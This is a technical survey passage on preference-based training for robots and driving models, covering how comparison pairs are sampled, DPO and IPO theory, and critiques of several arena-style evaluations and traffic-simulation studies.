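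Random drawing also determines how many pairs compare trajectories from different sources. Two random trajectories would pair a person with a script 42% of the time in RoboSet and 26% of the time in BridgeData V2. If a medium-expert set had equal numbers of trajectories from its two policies, about 50 of 100 comparisons would be between the medium policy and the expert. The expert would presumably win nearly all of these, so half of the labels would mainly show which policy is better. In a medium-replay set, almost every pair comes from two different versions of the policy, though versions close together in training may differ very little.

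Researchers can also choose whether to use each segment once or compare it with every other segment. One hundred separate comparisons use up to 200 segments, which could form 19,900 pairs. Scoring each segment individually, as Waymo did for its three paths per scene, makes all of those pairs available from 200 scores. But the pairs are not independent, because each segment appears in 199 of them. A segment with a mistakenly low score may lose every comparison.

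An and colleagues get more pairs by training a network on the human comparisons to predict preferences, then using it to label random pairs from the whole pool. The policy learns from these machine labels for a million training steps, so a few hundred human judgments have a very large influence. At first the predictor could give very different answers for two segments that overlapped almost completely. An and colleagues fixed this with a penalty that pushes its prediction for such pairs toward 50%.

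### Different starting states

Two random segments usually begin in different states. One may begin with a one-legged robot hopping steadily, and the other with the robot already falling. A rater will prefer the first even if the falling robot makes the best possible recovery. The label then depends more on what happened before the segments began than on the actions in them.

Unmatched starts also break the derivation of DPO, which needs a shared starting situation to cancel the term $\beta \log Z(x)$. For segments that begin in $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference between the rewards still contains

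$$\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$$

which is as expensive to compute as before. An and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different loss. It rewards the policy for choosing actions closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the rejected one. They mention an older method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli that did require matched starts and fresh rollouts from the current policy, which made it hard to use data that already existed.

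Averaged over three locomotion tasks, their method scores 103 on medium-expert data and 55 on medium-replay data, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. IQL, a standard algorithm with access to the true rewards, scores 92 and 73. The lack of expert trajectories in medium-replay data can't explain the whole gap between the methods there, since IQL learned from the same data. It may explain part of the gap, because a method that stays close to recorded actions suffers more when few of them are good. The comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing policy versions.

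### Human and synthetic labels

Raters in these studies follow written rules. For a simulated cheetah, An and colleagues did the rating themselves and preferred the robot that ran farther, using steadier posture as the tiebreaker. They also tested a *scripted teacher*, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. Two of the three preference methods performed about as well with its labels as with human labels, but the third did much worse. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable. The third method's result justifies that caution, but it doesn't show which differences in the labels caused the decline.

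A vision-language model can also act as the judge. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), the model compares videos of simulated rollouts and picks the better one, and the researchers rank policies from its choices. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people judge videos of two policies that start from identical conditions in the same simulation. The raters must also explain their choice in writing, which the researchers found made the labels more accurate.

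### Comparing policies on real robots

RoboArena (Atreya and colleagues) relies on evaluators being able to reset a real scene closely, though not exactly, for example by putting a cup back in nearly the same place. A central server picks two policies at random. Without knowing which policies they are, the evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs one policy after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. Every pair is cross-source by design, and the server can identify both behavior policies.

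Conditions are matched only within a pair, and this causes trouble for the Bradley-Terry model. As Atreya and colleagues explain, the model assumes that all comparisons take place under identical conditions. A task that is too hard for both policies reveals little about either, and a policy may be good at drawers and poor at towels. They therefore use

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

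Here $\theta$ is a policy's general ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of task group $t$, $\nu_t$ is that group's share of the trials, and $\psi$ adjusts for a policy that is unusually good or bad at one group. An algorithm infers the groups from the preferences alone.

Each term has the form of a probability that $A$ succeeds while $B$ fails. Suppose the abilities are 1 and 0 and there are no adjustments. At difficulty 0, $A$ alone succeeds in 37% of trials and $B$ alone in 13%. At difficulty 4, the figures are 4.7% and 1.7%. The odds are 2.7 to 1 in both cases, so difficulty affects how often only one policy succeeds but not which policy is favored. Only the adjustments $\psi$ can change the favorite from one task group to another. In all other trials, both policies succeed or both fail, even though the protocol calls for a choice between them every time.

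To check their rankings, Atreya and colleagues had the evaluators run the other five policies on each task. This produced 4,284 rollouts, seven for each of 612 comparisons, and they ranked the policies by average progress across all of them. The rollouts could form 12,852 pairs with matched tasks, but evaluators gave a preference for only one pair per task. The pairwise rankings agreed better with this full ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favored RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks and included the same rollouts as the pairwise comparisons, while the conventional test used other tasks.

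### How much the rankings can support

A Bradley-Terry fit always produces a complete ranking, even from very little data. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed RoboArena's results with a method that limits the probability of any wrong ordering to 10% and leaves policies unranked when the evidence is too weak. With 5,106 rollouts of seven policies, the method could not separate the top five. RoboArena's public leaderboard, which uses a version of Bradley-Terry, ordered them all, but second and third place swapped as the number of rollouts grew from 2,450 to 5,106.

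Badithela and colleagues also call some Bradley-Terry rankings incorrect because they conflict with the order their own method establishes. This criticism is weaker, because their method ranks policies by average progress, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses preferences. Evaluators often have a preference even when progress is equal, and they could consistently prefer a policy that makes slightly less progress.

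Nguyen and colleagues collected far more comparisons, 5,699 at 124 sites between September 17 and October 28, 2026. They hired full-time operators and tested five specialized robot policies and three general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Operators did not know which two systems they were comparing, but they might still recognize a general model if it paused noticeably between movements.

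Nguyen and colleagues tested the rankings by repeatedly dividing the sites into two halves and ranking the systems separately in each. For two of the robots, the two rankings put about 85% of system pairs in the same order. For the SO-101 arm, the figure was only 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from chance. The main ranking is based on whether each system completed the task and how difficult the task was. The researchers used the operators' preferences only in a secondary check.

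They also stopped choosing pairs uniformly after an initial round. The probability of choosing pair $a$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of comparisons of that pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is its estimated variance. This is the expected reduction in uncertainty from one more trial. With equal variances, a pair with 10 earlier comparisons is about 30 times as likely to be chosen as one with 100. The method reached 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform choice needed about 1,000. It makes good use of expensive robot time, but it also gives the dataset an uneven sampling distribution. Anyone who later trains on these comparisons would need the selection probabilities to correct for it.

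### A supply of failures

Evaluations like these produce many failures by learned policies, which demonstration datasets mostly lack. None of the eight systems in RoboColosseum completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 for difficulty on a ten-point scale to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. DROID also contains failures, but they come from human teleoperators, whose mistakes may be quite different from those of a learned policy.

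Comparing two failed attempts is useful only if one is better than the other. On the hardest tasks in RoboColosseum, unsuccessful rollouts completed an average of 3.5% of the required steps, compared with 56.6% on the easiest. A general AI model and a specialized policy made equal progress in 242 of 901 comparisons. If neither robot reaches a cup, for example, an operator may still prefer one attempt, but that preference is unlikely to help much in training a policy to pick up the cup.

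## When the preferred trajectory is human and the rejected one is the machine's

RoboArena and WOD-E2E both depend on people to judge the trajectories. The easiest way to build preference pairs needs no judges. Engineers take a recorded human trajectory, sample another from their own model in the same situation, and mark the human one as preferred and the model's as rejected. They can repeat the sampling to get as many cross-source pairs as they want from one log.

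Avoiding human labeling saves the most time in crowded scenes. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) studies traffic models, which simulate all the cars and pedestrians in a scene at once. To estimate how long human labeling would take, Tian and Goel asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism. Ranking a pair took an average of 0.7 seconds with one road user in the scene and 42 seconds with 80. They estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label their training data.

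The recipe labels the human trajectory as the better one in every pair. This label is sometimes wrong, since people make mistakes that a good planner avoids. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem with language models, whose answers may be as good as the human ones, in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. Occasional wrong labels can average out. The more serious problem is that human and machine trajectories also differ in ways that have little to do with quality, and a model trained with DPO learns those differences too.

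### The score that DPO learns

For one situation, let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred trajectories and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose engineers draw from the two independently. Take two particular trajectories, $A$ and $B$. A pair has $A$ preferred and $B$ rejected with probability $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. Among the pairs that contain both, the share with $A$ preferred is therefore

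$$\frac{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)}{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)+\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(A)}{\pi_l(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(B)}{\pi_l(B)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the hidden score. Nobody judged anything, yet the labels fit the model exactly. DPO fits $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to that score, up to a constant, so the policy with the lowest loss is

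$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\tau\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_l(\tau\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves this result in a different way and stresses that it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. The independent draws produce a Bradley-Terry pattern by themselves, even if no rater follows the model.

In ordinary preference data, the preferred and rejected trajectories are usually not independent, because whether a trajectory is preferred depends on the one it is compared with. Independence is much more plausible here, because the human drove without seeing the model's sample and the model generates its sample without seeing what the human did next. The theorem therefore fits this way of building pairs better than the standard one.

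The theorem assumes, as DPO usually does, unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Real logs contain one human trajectory per scene, so the network must estimate the ratio by generalizing across similar scenes. The theorem also requires human and model trajectories to overlap. If the model never moves as smoothly as a person, the ratio for smooth trajectories is infinite and the loss has no minimum, because training can always lower it by widening the gap.

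### A smooth failure to yield

Suppose a human approaching a crossing drives smoothly 90% of the time and yields to the pedestrian 80% of the time, while the model drives smoothly 20% of the time and yields 50% of the time. For both, driving smoothly and yielding are independent.

| Trajectory | Human | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, yields | 0.72 | 0.10 | 7.2 |
| Smooth, does not yield | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
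| Jerky, yields | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Jerky, does not yield | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The learned score is higher for a smooth failure to yield than for a jerky yield, though the pedestrian would presumably prefer the jerky yield. In pairs that contain both, the smooth failure is the preferred trajectory 90% of the time.

The score produces this order because smoothness distinguishes the two sources better than yielding does. A smooth trajectory has a ratio 36 times that of a jerky one that yields equally, while yielding multiplies the ratio by only 4. The calculation doesn't include how much anyone cares about each trait. If the model yielded 79% of the time, yielding would multiply the ratio by just 1.06.

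The difference in smoothness can also slow the policy's learning of everything else. In 72% of the pairs, the human trajectory is smooth and the model's is jerky. Once the policy has learned to favor smooth trajectories by the factor of 36, it ranks those pairs correctly with high confidence, and DPO's weight on each falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. Most of the remaining information about yielding comes from the 26% of pairs in which both trajectories are smooth or both are jerky. If three features distinguished human from model trajectories as smoothness does, fewer than 2% of pairs would match on all three.

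### When the recipe reproduces the human

The recipe can still give a good policy. If the rejected samples come from the reference policy, then $\pi_l=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and with $\beta=1$ the two cancel in the formula, leaving $\pi_w$, the human distribution. In the example, the score for a jerky yield is far too low, but the model makes that maneuver with probability 0.40, and multiplying this by 0.2 gives the human probability of 0.08.

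Other values of $\beta$ lead elsewhere. For the same crossing, with the model as the reference policy, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Drives smoothly | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 94% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the preferred examples limit how good the policy can become. This holds for $\beta=1$, but with $\beta=0.5$, the paper's formula gives a policy that yields more reliably than the human it learned from.

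A low $\beta$ exaggerates bad habits in the same way. Suppose people roll through a stop sign 10% of the time and the model does so 5% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy rolls through 10% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting for language models, the formula gives 99%. Real training usually stops well short of the exact minimum, so the actual rate is unlikely to get that high. But training still pushes the policy to roll through more often, which is worrying, because the pairs reward whatever people do more often than the model.

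The wrong ranking is also dangerous when engineers use the score by itself, for example to choose among a planner's candidate paths. When a child runs into the road and a smooth stop is impossible, people brake hard, but the logs contain few such cases. A score learned mainly from ordinary crossings may favor a smooth path on which the car doesn't stop for the child.

### Self-play and adversarial imitation

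Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a language-model method from 2024, repeats this training in rounds. After each round, engineers draw new rejected samples from the updated model, which also becomes the new reference policy. Traits the model has already copied no longer distinguish its samples from the human ones. Once a driving model is as smooth as human drivers, the remaining differences, such as how it yields, have more influence on training.

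The density-ratio formula implies that each round, if it reaches its exact minimum, multiplies the gap between the model's log odds and the human's by $1-1/\beta$. With $\beta=2$, the gap halves every round. With $\beta=0.5$, it changes sign without shrinking, so the share of yields in the example alternates between 50% and 94%. Below 0.5, the swings grow. Short rounds avoid these swings because they move the policy only part of the way to the minimum.

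Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning. In that older family of methods, a discriminator network learns to separate expert behavior from the learner's, and the learner then changes to raise the score the discriminator gives it. In SPIN, a single network does both jobs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also compares SPIN with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and notes that both train on the model's own rollouts.

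Adversarial methods and DPO use the same score. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, give the ideal discriminator as $D=\pi_w/(\pi_w+\pi_l)$, where $\pi_l$ is the current policy. The learner's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, simplifies to $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. So at any given point in training, an adversarial method has the same problem with smoothness as DPO.

Sun and van der Schaar also explain why one might prefer this to ordinary copying. Copying penalizes a policy for missing anything that people do, while their adversarial objective penalizes it for doing things that people don't. The two objectives agree if the network can match people perfectly, but the difference may matter if it can't. Suppose half of all drivers pass a parked truck on the left and half on the right. A limited network trained to copy both may put some probability on the path through the truck, whereas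 the adversarial objective favors choosing one side.

This advantage may be small when engineers draw fresh rejected samples at every step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that for small $\beta$, such training is close to plain imitation with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Near the reference policy, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the updates away from the policy's own samples average out to zero, leaving only the updates toward the human examples.

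The paper tests this on a language model with two datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, online DPO scored 19.0 and 37.6, against 18.7 and 35.8 for plain imitation of the same preferred answers. The paper describes the results as nearly identical. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of ten comparisons across five benchmarks, so the rejected samples may have helped a little, but they require a lot of extra computation for such a small gain.

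Self-play has two further difficulties. One is that nothing limits the size of SPIN's implicit reward, which can grow very large when some trait separates the sources reliably. Li, Zhang and colleagues bound the reward with an extra penalty and report consistent improvements on language models. With their penalty, the ideal reward for a trajectory is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_w-\pi_l}{\pi_w+\pi_l}$$

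In the crossing example, this gives rewards of 0.76, 0.29, −0.67 and −0.90, in the order of the first table. The bound keeps the rewards small, but a smooth failure to yield still scores higher than a jerky yield. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy, which is doubtful for a small traffic model that can't move as smoothly as a person.

The other difficulty appears when self-play succeeds. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) argues that as the model's samples approach the human ones, the objective becomes a constant and any policy is optimal, which makes training unstable. This is correct if each sample is identical to its human counterpart. If the two are only independent draws from the same distribution, the usual logistic loss is still lowest in expectation when the policy stays unchanged. But the preference labels are then random, and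 a finite dataset can easily push the policy in a random direction.

### Evidence of the smoothness problem

The crossing example is invented, but Tian and Goel observed much the same thing in simulated traffic. They warn that when preferred data come from one source and rejected data from another, training may emphasize the differences between the sources over what makes the behavior good.

Tian and Goel trained a discriminator to distinguish recorded traffic from their own model's simulations, and it was right 83% of the time. They then used it to rank pairs of the model's simulations. It often scored fairly smooth paths above zigzag ones, even when the smooth traffic behaved strangely. In one example, it gave a zigzagging but otherwise humanlike simulation a 0.19 probability of being preferred, and it gave 0.88 to a smooth simulation in which vehicles were stuck on the road.

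The problem arises because most recorded vehicles move smoothly, while nothing forces the model's vehicles to obey the physics of a car. Tian and Goel give good evidence that it can occur, but they show selected examples and don't report how often the discriminator ranks such pairs incorrectly. The discriminator was also a separate network, so its mistakes are only indirect evidence about a policy trained with DPO.

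### Ranking the model's own samples

Tian and Goel rank the model's own rollouts by their distance from the human log, rather than using the log as the preferred trajectory. They sample 64 rollouts per scene, label the 16 nearest as preferred and the 16 farthest as rejected, and discard the middle 32. This gives 16 same-source pairs per scene without human labeling.

The distance comes from *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Five features describe each road user at each moment: whether it has collided, its distance from the road edge, its clearance from others, its control effort and its speed. Their weights are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1. The method matches the moments of the rollout to the moments of the log at the lowest total cost and adds up the costs over all $N$ road users:

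$$d(\tau,\tau_h)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\mu^i}\;\sum_{t,t'}\mu^i_{t,t'}\;c\big(\phi^i_t(\tau),\,\phi^i_{t'}(\tau_h)\big)$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the log, $\phi^i_t$ contains the features of road user $i$ at time $t$, $c$ is the weighted difference between two sets of features, and $\mu^i_{t,t'}$ is how much of moment $t$ is matched to moment $t'$.

A car that stops as the human did, but one second later, is only a small distance from the human log, because the method can match moments at different times. The drawback is that the method ignores the order of those moments. If the log slows from 10 to 5 to 0 meters per second and a rollout speeds up from 0 to 5 to 10, the distance on speed alone is zero. The other features will often distinguish the two, but this isn't guaranteed.

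The features also exclude position, so a rollout that turns left where the human turned right can rank close to the log if its speed and clearances are similar. This seems sensible when both turns are acceptable.

### Results in simulated traffic

Tian and Goel started from MotionLM, a model with one million parameters trained on Waymo's motion data. They call this data expert demonstrations, though Waymo's own car was sometimes driving itself. This matters little in scenes with up to 128 road users, but would matter to anyone who applied their method only to the path of Waymo's car.

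The models saw one second of each scene and had to generate the next eight. *Realism* measures how probable the recorded traffic is, as estimated from 32 of the model's rollouts. *minADE* is the average distance between the log and the closest rollout, so lower is better. *Accuracy* is how often the trained model gives the higher probability to the rollout that the transport distance ranks closer to the log. Both preference methods used 16 pairs per scene.

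| Model | Accuracy | Realism | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | Not reported | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Human preferred, all samples rejected | 0.52 | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| Own samples ranked by transport distance | 0.84 | 0.739 | 1.413 |

The difference in accuracy is the least persuasive result, because Tian and Goel's own distance measure defines the correct answers and their method trains on that ranking. The accuracy of 0.84 mainly shows that the training worked. The accuracy of 0.52 is more informative. It is barely above chance, so rejecting every sample taught the model almost nothing about which of its rollouts resembled the human's.

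Realism is a better test, although it uses the same features as the distance. Rejecting everything left realism unchanged and increased minADE by 10%. Tian and Goel's method increased realism by 0.018 and minADE by 1%. They give no margins of error, so a difference of 0.001 could be noise, but 0.018 is large compared with most other differences in their experiments.

Tian and Goel also tracked the probabilities that the model assigned to the logs and rollouts during training. The logs started out far more probable because the model had already trained on them. Rejecting every rollout raised the probability of the logs further but left the probabilities of good and bad rollouts roughly unchanged.

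Nearly all of the gain came from staying on the road. The map compliance score rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while the interaction score rose from 0.778 to 0.786 and the motion score fell from 0.417 to 0.415. This is roughly what the density-ratio formula predicts. When both trajectories come from the same jerky model, the jerkiness mostly cancels out, so it no longer distorts the comparison, but the model also learns little about moving smoothly.

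The main results table appears to contain an error. It lists the same three component scores (0.415, 0.786 and 0.867) for Tian and Goel's method and for Trajeglish, a rival model with 35 million parameters, but their totals are 0.739 and 0.721 respectively. Weights of about 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35 reproduce the other models' totals to within about 0.002, and applying them to these scores gives 0.740. The scores therefore probably belong to Tian and Goel's method and are wrong for Trajeglish. This affects Tian and Goel's comparison with larger models but not their argument against rejecting every sample.

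### The yardstick matters too

Tian and Goel's other experiments don't support the conclusion that same-source pairs solve the problem. When they ranked the same model's rollouts by ADE, the plain distance in meters, realism fell to 0.714, which is worse than rejecting every rollout. Ranking by the transport distance gave 0.724 with collisions as the only feature, but 0.710 with progress alone and 0.705 with comfort alone.

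Other driving methods that compare a planner's own samples likewise depend on how they rank them, whether by a safety score, as for Shang and colleagues, or with a vision-language model, as in *VL-DPO*. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is closer to Tian and Goel's idea because it rewards a planner's samples for staying near the human path on average and for ending near the same point. The poor result with ADE is a reason for caution about such rewards, though this method differs in using reinforcement learning and in trying to match a particular driving style, for which the exact path may matter more.

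The rejected samples also mattered. When Tian and Goel only imitated the 32 rollouts nearest to the log, realism reached just 0.723. This training raised the probability of the bad rollouts along with the good ones, probably because both came from the same model and were hard for the network to distinguish.

### Too few pairs can make the model worse

Tian and Goel also varied the number of pairs per scene. With very few, such as one pair for every two scenes, preference training made the model less realistic. With more pairs, it made the model more realistic. At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, models trained on more pairs were more realistic, but even their realism eventually declined as the policy moved further from the reference.

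They attribute the harm to over-optimization, in which the model exploits an incomplete signal. Ordinary overfitting could also explain it. They report fine-tuning for 200,000 steps in all their experiments. If that includes this one, the model saw each pair 32 times as often with half a pair per scene as with 16. Under either explanation, the finding favors automatic ranking, because human labelers could hardly supply 16 pairs per scene.

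### Other ways to match the sources

Tian and Goel credit Sun and van der Schaar with an alternative remedy. Engineers fine-tune a copy of the model on the human demonstrations, then use samples from this "expert" model as the preferred trajectories and samples from the original model as the rejected ones. Because models generate both sets, they should share many quirks.

Suppose the fine-tuned model at the crossing drives smoothly 25% of the time and yields 70% of the time. The ratio is now 1.3 for a jerky yield and 0.75 for a smooth failure to yield, so the score correctly ranks the jerky yield higher.

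Tian and Goel object that the method requires training another model, and that this model's samples aren't always better. In this example, only the preferred trajectory yields in 35% of pairs and only the rejected one yields in 15%, which is a tolerable amount of noise. A bigger weakness for driving is that the original model has usually already trained on the same logs. More training on them may change it very little, and then the two models produce nearly identical samples and the pairs contain almost no information. Sun and van der Schaar worked with language models, for which human demonstrations are more likely to be new.

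Another approach is to hide from the discriminator the details that reveal whether a human or a machine produced the example. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, gave it only a small set of interpretable features of each answer. The resulting reward improved language models both with and without earlier training on demonstrations. A driving version might include collisions and right of way but leave out smoothness. Someone would have to choose the features, though, and Tian and Goel's results with progress alone and comfort alone show how poorly a bad choice can perform.

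Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backward from the policy that the engineers want. They assume that the preferred samples come from the reference policy itself. This is a reasonable approximation when the reference policy is a copy of human drivers. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected samples should then follow

$$\pi_l\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi^*}\right)^{\beta}$$

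Substituting this into the density-ratio formula gives $\pi^*$. For example, if the reference policy yields 80% of the time and the target is 95%, the rejected samples should yield 46% of the time with $\beta=1$, or 77% with $\beta=0.1$. Any trait that should stay the same must be equally common in the preferred and rejected samples. Won and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data and language models. Nobody can write down $\pi^*$ for driving, but the formula is still useful for checking a dataset. If the rejected trajectories are much jerkier than the preferred ones, DPO will also train the policy to drive more smoothly.

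### Indirect evidence from robots

Tian and Goel compared the two entirely in simulated traffic, and the robot evidence bears on their comparison only indirectly. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial imitation has succeeded on a variety of robot tasks, so learning to separate expert behavior from a robot's own can work in some settings. Such methods typically draw new rollouts as the policy improves, whereas a fixed set of pairs would keep rewarding the same signs of human control, such as a teleoperator's pauses.

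*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) uses a robot's own rollouts as examples to copy instead of rejecting them. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the researchers fine-tuned the policy only on expert demonstrations of picking things up, it completely lost the ability to put them down. They then added the policy's own rollouts to the training data, though many had not fully succeeded. Performance improved across their tasks, including picking things up.

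The rollouts also preserved skills that were not in the fine-tuning data. In a user study, the robot attempted the correct pushing motion in 82% of trials and the correct pouring or turning motion in 94%. A policy fine-tuned on expert demonstrations of every training task did so in 38% and 43%, respectively. These figures count attempts, not completed tasks, and the experiment did not use preference pairs. The results still show that imperfect rollouts can contain skills worth keeping, and marking all of them as rejected would push the policy away from those skills.

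## How the choice of trajectories to compare changes the learned policy

Tian and Goel used one model and one set of logs, but realism rose or fell depending on which trajectories they paired. The choice of pairs wouldn't matter with unlimited comparisons of every trajectory, a flexible enough network and judgments that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If a real project doesn't meet any one of these conditions, the choice changes what the car learns, even if every judgment is honest.

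### Preferences that go around in a circle

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist in a narrow lane. It can brake and follow, nudge left and pass, or continue past in the middle of the lane. Raters prefer braking to nudging, nudging to continuing, and continuing to braking, each 70% of the time. They might evaluate the nudge by how much room the cyclist has, but compare braking with continuing by the time lost.

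No set of scores fits these answers, because braking would have to score higher than nudging, nudging higher than continuing, and continuing higher than braking. DPO still produces a policy. If the dataset contains only brake-nudge and nudge-continue pairs, DPO can fit both exactly. A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ between two scores, so braking gets 0.85, nudging 0 and continuing −0.85. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that chooses equally among the three maneuvers, the results are:

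| Pairs in the dataset | Brake | Nudge | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake-nudge and nudge-continue | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Nudge-continue and continue-brake | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| Continue-brake and brake-nudge | 27% | 11% | 62% |
| All three, equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained on any two of the pairs chooses one trajectory more than 99.9% of the time. The policy that almost always brakes implies that 84% of raters would choose braking over continuing, but only 30% do.

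Disagreement among raters could not by itself produce a cycle this strong. A rater with a consistent ranking of the three maneuvers agrees with at most two of the three majority choices, so if every rater were consistent, the majority percentages would add up to at most 200. They add up to 210, so some raters must be changing their criteria from pair to pair.

Disagreement alone causes a milder version of the problem. Together, the cautious and impatient raters from the earlier example prefer a stop 6 meters short of a crossing to one 4 meters short (61%), 4 meters to 2 (61%), and 6 meters to 2 (56%). These preferences contain no cycle, and 6 meters wins both of its comparisons. But suppose the planner usually stops 2 meters short, and every pair includes one of those stops. DPO then scores the 4-meter stop 0.45 above the 2-meter stop and the 6-meter stop only 0.24 above it, so it ranks 4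 meters first, although most raters prefer 6 meters to 4.

Chen and colleagues call DPO's independence from sampling fragile. It holds only if the Bradley-Terry assumption does. If the assumption fails, there are three options $A$, $B$ and $C$ for which the log odds of preferring $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ do not add up to the log odds of preferring $A$ to $C$. Training on $A$-$B$ and $B$-$C$ pairs makes the learned log odds of $A$ over $C$ equal the sum, while training on $A$-$C$ pairs makes them equal the direct value. Adding a few of the missing pairs to each dataset changes the results only slightly, so the two policies still differ even when every pair has some chance of being compared.

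### Win rates depend on the opponents

Most of Chen and colleagues' analysis concerns Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a simpler solution. With $\beta$ again as the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is option $j$'s share of the sampled trajectories, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that raters prefer $i$ to $j$. The sum is option $i$'s average win rate against the sampled trajectories. Braking behind the cyclist has a high win rate when most sampled trajectories nudge and a low one when most continue.

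Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the majority's favorite first for every set of preferences. For any one set with such a favorite, some distribution does, and their proof uses one that samples better options more often. They consider such sampling plausible in practice, since people and well-trained models tend to produce good options more often than bad ones.

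They also show that IPO keeps the right order however the trajectories are sampled if, whenever raters prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, their preference for $A$ over $C$ is at least as strong as each of those preferences. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition. The pooled raters at the crossing do not, because their preference for 6 meters over 2 is weaker than their other two preferences. For them too, IPO would produce a policy that ranks 4 meters first if stops at 2 meters made up more than about 70% of the sample.

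Even when sampling doesn't change how the options rank, it affects how strongly the policy favors the best one. Suppose two good stops have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0, and a collision has a score of −4. Both stops almost always beat a collision, so their average win rates differ by only 0.03 if collisions make up 90% of the sample, but by 0.21 if they make up 10%. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both stops equal probability, the better stop becomes 1.4 times as likely as the other in the first case and 8 times as likely in the second. DPO with unlimited data would learn the true score gap of 1 in both cases.

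Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result and see it as both a benefit and a risk, because sampling more of the better options helps IPO distinguish them but also makes the policy less varied. They assume that both trajectories in a pair come from the same distribution. This assumption fits random pairs from a pooled robot dataset fairly well, but doesn't cover a dataset in which every pair compares a human trajectory with a model's.

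### A network that cannot express the preferences

Now suppose that raters do follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited. The choice of pairs still matters if no setting of the network can reproduce the raters' scores. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest scores that the policy can express:

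$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,\tau,\tau'} n_{x,\tau,\tau'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*(\tau\succ\tau'\mid x)\;\Big\|\;p_r(\tau\succ\tau'\mid x)\Big)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of score functions the network can produce, $p^*$ contains the raters' true preference probabilities, $p_r$ contains those implied by the scores $r$, and $n_{x,\tau,\tau'}$ counts how often the pair appears. If the network can express the true scores, every term is zero at the solution and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, reducing errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others, and the common pairs have the most influence.

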